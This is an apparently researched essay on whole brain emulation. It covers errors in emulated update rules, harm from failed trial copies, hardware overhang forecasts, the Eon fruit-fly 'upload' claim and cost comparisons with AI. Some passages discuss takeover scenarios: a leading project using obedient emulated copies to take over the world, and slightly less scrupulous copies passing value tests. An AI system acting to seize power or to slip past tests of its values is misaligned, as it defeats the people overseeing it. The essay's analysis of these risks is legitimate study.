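Small errors in the update rules would be harder to notice. Antidepressants that act on serotonin change how people process emotion, and stress and hormones affect what they remember. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might talk sensibly at first, but over months its temperament might change as if it had taken a mind-altering drug for years, though it would still be recognisably the same person. Larger errors could push it into states that no living brain can enter, leaving it in effect drunk or insane.

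Making a person much more intelligent would be a far bigger intervention than these errors, and repeated changes add up. Suppose that each of 100 upgrades shifts some trait, such as honesty, by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little for most tests to detect. The shifts would typically add up to one standard deviation if their directions were random, but to ten if they all went the same way because slightly less scrupulous copies do better in the tests.

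Shulman's remedy was to have earlier versions of an emulation test the values of later ones. This would catch sudden changes more reliably than slow faults that the versions share. Yudkowsky worried about clever people who seemed nice at first "all slowly going insane in the same way". Testers with the same fault as their subjects might judge those subjects perfectly normal.

### Failed trials

Searching for better brain designs by trial and error would harm many of the copies tested. If one copy in ten suffered serious distress in a round of 1,000 month-long tests, the round would cause more than eight years of suffering for a 1.2 percent gain in output. A year of such rounds would cause 500 years of suffering.

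Yudkowsky objected that people and governments often avoid what their own era considers very wrong, so a forecast can't assume that companies would run such trials. Hanson replied, as he did about savings, that companies could use volunteers. Consent is harder to rely on here because the unaltered original gives it, while a changed copy does the suffering. The copy's later consent also means little if the change made it more agreeable.

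Researchers could first test changes on emulated animals. Tests on emulated mice could show whether a change causes seizures or distress, but not whether it improves the ability to write mathematical proofs. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, argues that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real ones. By that standard, emulated mice would need protections like those of laboratory mice.

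Some protections would cost little. If a failed copy takes up 2 petabytes and storage costs $15 a terabyte, storing it paused instead of deleting it would cost $30,000, less than one hour of running it at 2026 prices. Someone could restore it later if a cure were found.

Human oversight would slow the search much more. At five times human speed, a subjective month takes six days, so a project could complete 60 rounds a year. If a review board of ordinary people took 30 days to approve each round, the project could complete only ten, and the yearly gain in output would fall from about 110 percent to 13 percent. Faster emulations would hardly help, because the board would still need 30 days. Emulated reviewers could work faster, but they might be copies of the people whose work they were checking.

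Someone who stole a copy could run trials on it without consent or review, so these limits also depend on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that open development would make emulation safer if owners can keep the computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if they can't.

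## Would the change come suddenly, and would one project lead it?

An emulation needs a scan, a set of brain models and enough hardware. How suddenly emulations change the economy depends on which of these is ready last. If hardware comes last, the first emulation runs on the largest machine its builders can afford. Few others can run at the same time, and their number grows only as computers get cheaper. If a working brain model comes last, decades after computers become powerful enough, those computers can run thousands or millions of copies as soon as somebody finds the model. The surplus of hardware beyond what the first emulation needs is called a hardware overhang.

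### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a common forecast that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg summarized the argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the forecast is right, the first human-level machine uses nearly all the hardware its owner can afford, and later progress depends on better hardware. But the forecast could be wrong, because the necessary insights may be rare and 10,000 researchers may not be able to do in one year what 1,000 do in ten. Hardware would then keep improving in the meantime, leaving a surplus when the insights arrive, and the change would be late and sharp. Sandberg thought it hard to argue for a change that was late and smooth. He added that emulation could produce the same surplus if neuroscience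 delayed it.

Suppose a working brain model took ten more years. If chip capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world's AI chips would have room for about 28 million emulations, up from about 2,000 at the end of 2026. But emulations might still be too expensive to use. If the price of running one followed the trend for memory size, it would fall from $40,000 an hour to about $1,700, which is still far more than an engineer's wage.

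Hardware for a demonstration is already affordable, since renting the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation would cost about $40 million for a thousand hours. Hardware cheap enough for emulated engineers to compete with human ones is probably one to three decades away. If scans and brain models were ready before then, the first emulations would be too expensive for ordinary work, and people could watch their price fall for years. If the scans and models were ready much later, owners could immediately put copies of the first emulation to work in ordinary jobs.

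### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how likely each technology is to come last. A Monte Carlo model draws unknown quantities at random many times and counts the outcomes. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each in five steps:

1. Draw the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on the electrical activity within neurons, and calculate the computing power this takes.
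2. Draw a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Fit a curve for computing power per dollar to a random sample of historical data. The curve rises and then levels off. The hardware date is the year in which the budget buys enough power.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 in which serious scanning research begins. Scanning succeeds about ten years later, with a standard deviation of ten years. The date for brain models has a standard deviation of 30 years.
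5. Take the latest of the three dates: T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_models).

He repeated the exercise with an older set of price data, and again with computing power growing exponentially and never levelling off.

| Version | Median arrival | Middle half of dates | Hardware last | Scanning last | Brain models last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Older price data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
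| Exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | usually | rarely | rarely |

The dates exclude scenarios in which hardware never becomes good enough. These make up 20 percent of scenarios in the main version and 51 percent with the older data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still quotes the 2064 median, but credits it to the 2008 roadmap.

Sandberg measures the overhang by how many emulations $1 million would buy when they first arrive, because he thinks emulations begin to compete with people at roughly $1 million each. If hardware is the last technology to be ready, $1 million buys between 0.001 and 1 emulations. At the low end, an emulation costs $1 billion, and on the slow price trend from the 2008 roadmap it would take about 19 years to fall to $1 million. If scanning or brain models come last, the most typical scenarios stay below 1,000 emulations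 per $1 million, but the top quarter reach several billion and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take such extremes.

They depend on very optimistic hardware prices. In Sandberg's median scenario, a dollar buys 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations a second by 2100. Computing power per dollar would have to rise tenfold every 4.4 years to reach that from the level of top supercomputers in 2024. So far, its growth has been closer to the roadmap's slow trend, a tenfold rise every 6.4 years. If growth continued at that slower rate, a dollar in 2100 would buy about 300,000 times less computing power than in Sandberg's median scenario. The exponential version, in which overhangs are mostly mild, may therefore be the better guide.

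That version also produces the late and smooth change that Sandberg had thought hard to defend in 2010. A late arrival leaves a hardware overhang if slow neuroscience caused the delay, but not if slow improvement in chips did. Even in the main version, emulation tends to arrive later when hardware is the limit, partly because Sandberg assumes that scanning research starts within 30 years. He describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

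### Which technology should come last?

In *Bad Emulation Advance*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson hopes that computing power will be the last technology needed for emulation to be ready. Computing power improves steadily and many competing firms sell it, so emulations would take over jobs gradually as their costs fell. Sandberg says there would also be plenty of warning, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals.

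If scanning came last, progress might still be fairly predictable, but the first person scanned could have billions or trillions of copies. Hanson thinks copies of that person and a few others might fill most jobs before anyone scanned a hundredth person. A reader asked why anyone with good models of cells would need scans, since they could simulate a baby and let it grow up. Hanson's 1994 essay suggests scans would still be needed because early engineers probably couldn't build a baby's brain from scratch or model its development correctly.

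Hanson worries most about models of cells coming last, because a sudden insight could then start the transition without warning. By then, most people might have stopped paying attention to a field that seemed to be making no progress. When he wrote the post, DARPA, the American military's research agency, was spending at least $40 million on brain-like chips. He complained that this was exactly the wrong research to fund, because better hardware made a gradual transition less likely.

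Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) think AI could bring emulations sooner. If AI helped brain modelling more than chip-making, hardware would be more likely to be the last required technology to be ready.

Eckersley and Sandberg agree with Hanson that emulation seems safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. But they think, less firmly, that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. A large store of scans might prevent one person's copies from taking every job, but it would risk the sudden breakthrough that worries Hanson.

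In his 1994 essay, Hanson used similar reasoning to argue against delaying emulation. If a government bans emulation for ten years while chips keep improving, copies will be cheaper and faster when the ban ends. The first few people scanned will have a larger advantage, because their copies can gain a lot of experience before competitors arrive. Hanson concluded that delay would make the transition more sudden and unequal, and increase the risk of military and social instability.

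This argument is strongest when hardware is already cheap. If brain models would otherwise be ready ten years before affordable hardware, a five-year pause in brain research would not change the overhang, because hardware would still come last. A pause might give governments time to prepare, which could partly offset the added suddenness.

### Would the first project pull ahead?

In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He thought news of a working emulation, however expensive, would attract far more investment. He couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He added that the first team to make an emulation might not be the first to sell one, or the first to make them very cheap.

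Shulman thought the lead would grow once the feedback loop started, because the leader would get research labour at cost and could copy its best staff. He very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the issues would let a leading firm stay privately owned. A firm that escaped nationalisation could sell music, games and books online without revealing who had made them, or persuade a few dozen billionaires and executives to provide computing time.

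Yudkowsky added that the advantage compounds, because the project with the cheapest emulations gets them "wholesale instead of retail". Its research is therefore also the cheapest, which makes its emulations cheaper still.

### What an emulation costs its owner

Hanson answered that Shulman and Yudkowsky had overlooked opportunity cost. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and other firms would pay $200 for the same work. An owner who keeps the engineer for research pays $50 and gives up $150 in profit, so the research costs $200 an hour, the same as it would cost a rival. The leader has more wealth, but anyone with wealth can invest in research. Hanson added that if firms gained much by supplying themselves at cost, they would form huge cooperatives. But conglomerates are usually more efficient after they split up.

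Hanson is right as long as the owner can rent out another emulation for $200. A sole supplier with a million copies probably can't. If n copies can find work at a price P(n), renting out one more adds

P(n) + n·P′(n)

to income, where P′(n) is the change in price caused by an extra copy. Suppose every 100,000 copies lower the hourly price by $20. With 375,000 copies rented out, the price is $125, and one more adds only $50 an hour, just enough to cover its running cost. The owner can put every further copy into research without giving up any profit. Hanson's argument therefore applies to the first few hundred thousand copies, and Shulman's to the rest.

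Hanson and Shulman each also made a claim elsewhere that weakens his own case. Hanson expected customers to take months or years to accept emulations, and the leader would have little rental income to lose during that time. Shulman expected online sales to raise a lot of money, but the more an emulation can earn this way, the more income the leader gives up by using it for research.

Shulman replied that the leader's secret knowledge would give it a far higher return on research spending than anyone else could get. Selling the technology would risk losing the secret and turning a monopoly into a competitive market. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies keep their code private and sell services. An emulation project could do the same, though it would then also have rental income to lose.

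The economist James Miller, who also took part in the debate, argued that the leader's profits would give it no financial advantage, because a rival that expected to be profitable in the long run could raise as much money as it needed on capital markets. Shulman replied that this works only if lenders trust the courts to enforce repayment and don't fear that a government will seize the firm. A borrower that succeeded completely might be too powerful for any court. Money also might not solve the rival's shortage of workers, since it would have to compete for a few thousand human specialists, while the leader could copy an emulated specialist for the price of a computer.

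### Secrets and the value of a year's lead

The dispute depends heavily on how long the leader could keep its methods secret. Hanson argued that humans gained an enormous lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't copy human innovations. Early farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads, since other people could learn from them. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer whose team set out to build tools that would help it build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ideas.

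Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for months, and armed forces for much longer. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but it kept its secrets from Nazi Germany more successfully. Loyal emulated engineers might leak less than human ones, but they would be easier to steal, since a thief who copied one would get an engineer who already knew the design.

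In Miller's scenario, *Billion Dollar Bots*, the existence of emulations would be hard to keep secret. He expected someone to build the first one at a loss, for the prestige. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand off-peak hours, enough to prove that an emulation worked even if it ran at a tenth of human speed. People would then start expecting cheap emulations years before any emulation took a job. Miller thought governments would spend trillions to get them first, and that the American and Chinese armed forces might take risks both would prefer to avoid.

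Even a short lead could matter in a fast-growing economy. If a leader and a follower both double in size every D years, a lead of L years makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as large as the follower. With today's doubling time of 15 years, a one-year lead makes the leader 5 percent larger. If both double every year, it makes the leader twice as large, and if they double every month, 4,096 times as large. So a one-year lead, which Hanson considered manageable, could be decisive at the growth rates he forecasts, unless knowledge also spread faster. The follower's own emulations would help it catch up. By Hanson's timetable, the economy would take about three years to reach annual doubling, so an early lead would give only a modest advantage unless the leader's software improved much faster than the economy grew.

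Secrecy would probably delay the effects on the wider economy and then make them more sudden. Outsiders would see little change until the leader released the emulations it had improved in private. Leaks would start growth earlier and let more firms take part.

### Would property be secure?

Hanson assumed that firms would keep trading and courts would keep enforcing contracts. He thought the leader might make trillions of dollars, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but self-interest would discourage either from destroying its customers. He considered emulation no more likely to produce a single winner than most other technologies that lower costs. He compared Shulman's account of states fighting for control to a "crazy paranoid rant".

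Shulman answered that peace was possible, but that keeping it during a race for a decisive technology would require either treaties with inspections or trust in the leading developer. Self-interest would also restrain a dominant state less if foreigners' labour was not worth trading for or taxing. Eckersley and Sandberg think much depends on computer security. They conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, and more likely to upset the balance between countries if computing time is easy to steal.

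If property is secure, the leading project has good reason to sell its services early, and investors have good reason to pay for more chips and factories. If property isn't secure, the leader may keep its emulations to itself and everyone may spend more on defence. The economy would then grow more slowly at first, although one project could still gain power very quickly.

### Would the copies stay loyal?

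Shulman described a government that scans only able, loyal people and keeps their copies loyal through testing and regular replacement, methods he later proposed for superorganisms. Hanson doubted that copies would cooperate so well, pointing out that twins fight and ideological movements split. He expected a profit-seeking firm to choose sane, productive people, who were unlikely to be fanatically loyal.

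In a follow-up post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman argued that Hanson's own scenario required very obedient emulations. Suppose a data centre houses millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. When a new programming language comes into use, copies of Bob, who knows it, do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so the owner evicts them all, which kills them. Hardware owners may lose their property if emulations resist eviction. But if emulations submit, owners have enough control over them that one project could use them to take over the world.

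But a person can also obey a law that everyone else helps to enforce and still refuse to join a coup. Hanson argued in 1994 that revolts are rare because the rebels can't be sure that they won't be the next victims. If short people killed all the tall people, for example, they might kill blond people next. This argument is less reassuring about the Alices, because they all face eviction at the same time and think alike, which would make a revolt much easier to organise.

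Loyal copies would let one organisation change its methods quickly, without bargaining with its staff. If copies were likely to rebel, owners would have to pay them more or run fewer of them, which would slow growth. Shulman imagined loyal workers building infrastructure within days, but he assumed they would run far faster than current chips allow.

### Large projects and slow customers

The two sides also disagreed about what a project gains from size. If a large hardware base speeds up software research as much as Shulman expected, a leader can advance quickly without customers. If most progress comes from many small improvements, as Hanson expected, a leader would learn more by selling early, because its customers would find some of those improvements. The whole economy would then speed up along with the leader.

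Cheap hardware helps both leaders and challengers. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that more hardware progress creates a larger hardware overhang and a faster intelligence explosion, but also gives small projects a better chance. The leader may therefore be hardest to predict if the change is very sudden.

For most firms, the delay would come from regulators, customers and their own organisation. Hanson expected it to take months or years to get approval, learn how to sell emulated workers and redesign workplaces around them. Selling online, as Shulman described, would avoid much of this for games and books, but not for hospitals or factories. If the ratio of emulated to human work doubled every six months, emulations would take more than three years to go from doing 1 percent of all work to doing half.

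In a later summary of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects the transition to last "roughly a decade", after which the economy may double every few months or faster. A leading project could shorten the early part by improving emulations in private. But to speed up the rest of the economy, it would still have to build power stations and factories, or persuade others to.

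## Would emulations arrive before other machine minds, and could they compete?

Forecasts of an emulation economy usually assume that emulations will be the first machines able to do most human jobs. If other kinds of AI can do those jobs first and at lower cost, employers will have little reason to pay for emulated workers, and AI will also do the research on emulation.

### Why Hanson expected emulations first

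Hanson based *The Age of Em* on the premise that copying a brain would prove easier than designing a mind. He estimated that, at the past rate of progress, a typical subfield of ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to reach human ability. He expected emulations within roughly a century, but said the date mattered less than whether they arrived before other human-level AI. New AI demonstrations didn't change his mind, because he remembered older ones that had looked just as impressive at the time.

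His forecast for AI now looks too slow. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It still fails at plenty of work that a professional would complete, but few people would now expect it to take centuries to learn to do that work.

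Hanson has nevertheless grown more confident. In the book he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 5 percent of possible futures. In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he put the chance that it would be a useful guide at 80 percent, arguing that the scenario stays relevant even if emulations earn only 10 percent of world income soon after they appear. By this argument, emulations could arrive after other machine minds as long as they could still find paid work.

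### Which brains have researchers mapped?

A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues on wiring maps and on recordings of single neurons in living animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | Half of the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | 80 percent of the brain |
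| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 of about 450 cubic millimetres | 1 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 of more than a million cubic millimetres | Tiny areas, in patients |

Even in the mapped piece of human brain, people had fully corrected the computer's tracing of only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons, according to a 2025 count by Zanichelli and colleagues.

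The newest complete map covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It came from a decade-long partnership, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. An earlier map of a fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years. MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate that mapping a mouse's brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

A connectome is only part of what a brain model needs. Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. Researchers have to work these out partly by recording living brains, and nobody has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. Even the worm, which has the fewest neurons in the table, is hard to record. As it crawls, its head swings nearly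 twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no software can track. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of their neurons.

### Worms and flies that can't learn

The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, joins a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and reproduces basic movements. It doesn't represent any individual worm.

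Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain in 2024. They gave all 140,000 or so neurons the same properties. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses the total, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

w_ij = c·A_ij,

where A_ij is the number of synapses, counted as negative if they inhibit, and c is a single constant that the team found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the model in patterns that reasonably matched recordings from real flies. That is a lot to get from wiring and one adjustable number. But the model fell well short of a virtual fly. Schons notes that most of the simulated brain was silent during the test, so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response.

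Neither model can learn, because nothing in it changes with experience. When a real fly finds food near a certain smell, its synapses change, so the smell affects it differently the next time. In the fly model, c and A_ij stay fixed, so after activity dies away, the next trial starts from the same connections. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory.

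To fix this, researchers need the update rules, which are hard to observe. Microscopes that can resolve every synapse in a piece of brain work on dead tissue, so each brain yields a single picture that doesn't show how or why its synapses changed. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at chosen moments and measure their molecules. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number is closer to what an emulation needs, because nobody has worked out the full update rules for even one type of neuron.

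### The fly "upload" of March 2026

On 8 March 2026, the head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual fly walking to some food, stopping to clean itself, and eating.

Two days later, the company explained how it worked in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026):

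1. Virtual food or dust activates sensory neurons in the 2024 brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. A program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, such as two for steering and one for forward speed.
4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The fly's new position changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats.

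A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly the few they used affected the body. The post acknowledges that the activity shown in the visual system had little effect on behaviour, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. It doesn't explain how the company arrived at 91 percent.

Critics objected that most of the fly's behavior came from the body rather than the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* says that a short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body able to balance and walk by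 itself can hide a brain model's mistakes. The foundation, which works on how to validate emulations, would instead check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's.

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington got a virtual fly to walk by connecting its body to a simulated worm's nervous system and training a network to translate between the two, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. So a convincing walk isn't evidence that the brain model is correct. Brunton's method differed slightly from the one Eon describes, because her team trained the link between brain and legs, whereas Eon says it set that link by hand. A fairer test of Eon's fly would replace its brain with a randomly wired one and see whether the behaviour changed. Eon's post reports no such test.

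Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter it was fair to say that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly". He also co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, which discloses his stake in Eon.

The male fly map may allow better tests because it includes the nerve cord, but people first used it for a wave of internet stunts. In September 2026, Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One simulated fly that appeared to play the video game *Beat Saber* had been trained on a single track and made little use of what it saw.

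### What a mouse and a human would cost

Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives these estimates for the first convincing emulations and calls the mouse and human figures optimistic.

| Brain | Cost | Date | If things go worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or fish larva | About $100 million | 3 to 8 years from now | |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 years later |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

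The estimates for a human brain therefore run as high as hundreds of billions of dollars and as late as the late 2090s. Sandberg's older median of 2064 falls within that range of dates. The dates for mice and humans also depend on first emulating a smaller brain successfully.

Prices must fall a long way to meet even the optimistic figures. Schons expects a first human wiring map alone to cost about $100 billion at current prices. Until recently, most of the expense came from having people correct the computer's tracing of neurons. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust put the cost of imaging a mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million and the cost of human correction at $7 billion to $21 billion. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron on the mapped piece of human brain, and at that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER cuts this labour about 80-fold,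 but a whole brain would still need nearly two million people working full time for a year. Many experts expect the work to become almost fully automatic soon.

Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of any one person. This is a serious problem for the economic argument, which starts with a trained engineer or lawyer whose skills come with the copy. A generic brain would have to learn a profession, which would require accurate update rules. Emulations that could take jobs would therefore probably arrive later than the dates in the table.

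### Steps that AI couldn't skip

AI could bring these dates forward, though Schons doubts that its gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. Suppose that AI able to do nearly all human research already existed. It could trace neurons, write brain models and choose experiments quickly. It would still have to wait for cells and chemicals:

1. **Learn the update rules (3 to 12 months).** Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature. Researchers would need at least one batch to find the rules and another to check them.
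2. **Test the method on mice (2 to 4 months).** They would scan a mouse's brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Each mistake would add weeks or months.
3. **Scan a person (2 to 4 months).** Preserving, swelling and staining the tissue takes several weeks however many machines are available. The process destroys the brain, so nobody could go back for a molecule that the scan had missed.

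These stages add up to between 7 and 20 months. If molecular simulations could replace most of the work with living neurons, the total might fall to about six months, but more than a year seems more likely. A careful project might test monkeys too, and testing the emulated person for a subjective year would add another 73 days.

The fast schedule also needs a lot of equipment. In expansion microscopy, technicians swell brain tissue with a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. With the best published version, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Faster optics could reduce this to 16,000 years, if engineers can keep the images as sharp. Finishing in two to four months would then take 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes, and manufacturers now make a few hundred of this kind a year. The parts alone would cost $2.4 billion to $9.6 billion.

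Even on an optimistic view, human emulation is at least two decades away without such AI. Such AI might cut that to a year or two, but it would already be doing the work that emulations were supposed to do. Emulations could come first only if AI progress slowed sharply and stayed slow for decades.

### Centuries in ten months

Hanson argued that if emulations came before ordinary AI, even a short lead could be enough. Some readers thought that AI would follow within hours, leaving no emulation era worth studying. Hanson estimated that AI would take three centuries, or 20 doublings of an economy that doubles every 15 years. If emulations appeared halfway, ten doublings would remain, which would take ten months in an economy that doubled monthly. But he expected emulations to run fast enough to fit a working life of a century or more into each doubling, so they would experience at least ten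 centuries in those ten months.

Hanson considered several ways emulations might bring AI sooner. He thought studying emulated brains might at most double the speed of AI research, which would still leave five doublings. Critics also imagined a million excellent researchers running at a million times human speed, who would finish three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that they would cost as much as a trillion emulations at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them.

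The argument depends on speed. To live a century in a month, an emulation must run 1,200 times faster than a person, close to the typical 1,000 times that Hanson gives in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. At five times human speed, about the most that a cluster of current chips might manage, an emulation would live just over four subjective years in ten months. If AI arrives first, the argument works against emulations, because fast AI researchers could improve AI a great deal in the year or more that the scanning and testing take.

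### Emulations, people and AI systems compared

An hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000 at 2026 prices, depending on the emulation's speed. The table compares this with the cost of the alternatives, assuming a person would need three hours to write a 2,000-word memo.

| What is compared | Emulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of skilled work | $8,000–$40,000 | $200 for a person |
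| A 2,000-word memo | $24,000–$120,000 | 3 to 9 cents for an AI system |
| Use of 20,000 AI chips | 1 emulation | 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model |

Only the first row compares prices for the same thing, an hour of the same kind of person's work. In that row, the emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much.

The memo comparison makes AI look too cheap. It includes only the cost of the finished text, about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for), and assumes that both memos are equally good. An AI system that did research and wrote many drafts might use a thousand times as many tokens. The memo would then cost $30 to $90, and the emulation would cost hundreds or thousands of times as much, rather than up to four million times as much.

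In the last row, a copy of an AI model is not equivalent to one worker, because it can serve many users at once and may be better than a person at one task and useless at another. Future models may also be larger, and if each copy needed 100 chips, the same hardware would run only 200 copies. None of these figures includes the cost of training the AI or scanning the brain.

Emulations would still be far more expensive after all these corrections, and there are reasons to expect the gap to last. Evolution had to build brains from living cells, and much of what brains compute has nothing to do with office work. Engineers designing an AI system can leave out whatever the job doesn't require, but engineers improving an emulation have to keep the person intact. If building emulations requires advanced AI, emulations will also have to compete with that AI from the start.

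The growth models from earlier sections would still apply in this case, because they require only workers that factories can make, and AI systems would meet that requirement. But the feedback loop in which emulated researchers improve brain emulation would lose its purpose.

### Where emulations could still matter

Emulations would have their best chance if governments halted AI development. Governments that judged AI too dangerous might still allow copies of people, whose motives are at least familiar. If the halt came before AI could do most of the research on emulation, it would have to last decades. A halt with a 5 percent chance of ending each year has only a 28 percent chance of lasting 25 years. If the halt came later, and governments let existing AI systems work on emulation, a year or two might be enough. Governments would also have to permit large clusters of chips, which a ban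 on AI development would probably restrict.

Some work calls for a particular person. A company's investors may trust only its founder, and a family may want a grandmother rather than a skilled companion. Neither an AI imitation nor a generic emulation would have the person's memories. But the person would have to accept a destructive scan, and buyers would need to be confident that errors in the update rules had not changed the emulation's character. Emulations of a few people might be worth $8,000 an hour, but they would not make the economy double every month.

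Emulations might also become far cheaper. One central estimate of the computation needed to match the brain's useful work is 10¹⁵ operations a second, several hundred times less than an efficient emulation would use on current chips. If engineers could distil a person into a network of that size, it might run on about 15 H100s for $30 an hour, well below an engineer's wage. Such emulations could compete with people, but it is much less certain that they could compete with AI, because AI designers could use the same techniques without having to preserve a particular person. Low cost would help most if combined with one of the other two cases.

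### Could emulation fail altogether?

Earlier sections described two reasons emulation could be impossible in principle. Neurons might do something no computer can calculate, or brains might have no level below which details can safely be ignored. A more practical objection is that we may be unable to get the necessary information, even if a computer could use it.

A person's behaviour may depend on the chemical state of each synapse as well as on wiring. Electron microscopes show the wiring but very little of the chemistry. Expansion microscopy can label particular molecules, but researchers must know in advance which ones matter, and preserving the tissue may destroy some chemical states. Zanichelli and colleagues add that recordings of normal brain activity often fit many different models equally well. Those models could still make different predictions in a new situation. Experimenters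 can choose between them in a worm or a fly by switching individual neurons on and off, but nobody could do this throughout a living human brain. Engineers might therefore build an emulation with the right wiring and have no way to find out whether it would behave as the original person would.

The proposed solution is to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does, then apply the same rules to human scans. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. The worm's history is discouraging, since researchers published its first wiring map in 1986 and still have no faithful emulation. Schons blames the difficulty of recording from worms, which is reasonable, but the method still has no successes to support it.

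People also disagree about how much error a mind can tolerate. In the discussion below *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argued that artificial networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and that large brains probably depend less than small ones on any single neuron. Another replied that such damage is random and tends to cancel out, whereas an emulation that left out a type of signal would be wrong everywhere in the same direction. This reader's example was LSD, which transforms experience even though a microgram in the brain amounts to only about ten molecules per synapse. The first reader answered that LSD also affects small groups of neurons in a dish, so testers would notice the error there before they built a whole brain.

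Tests in dishes catch only the errors that show up there, and a fault in learning or temperament may appear only in a whole animal. A fly model would provide much stronger evidence if it learned to avoid a new smell as living flies do, without anyone training its controllers for that task, but no existing model can do this.
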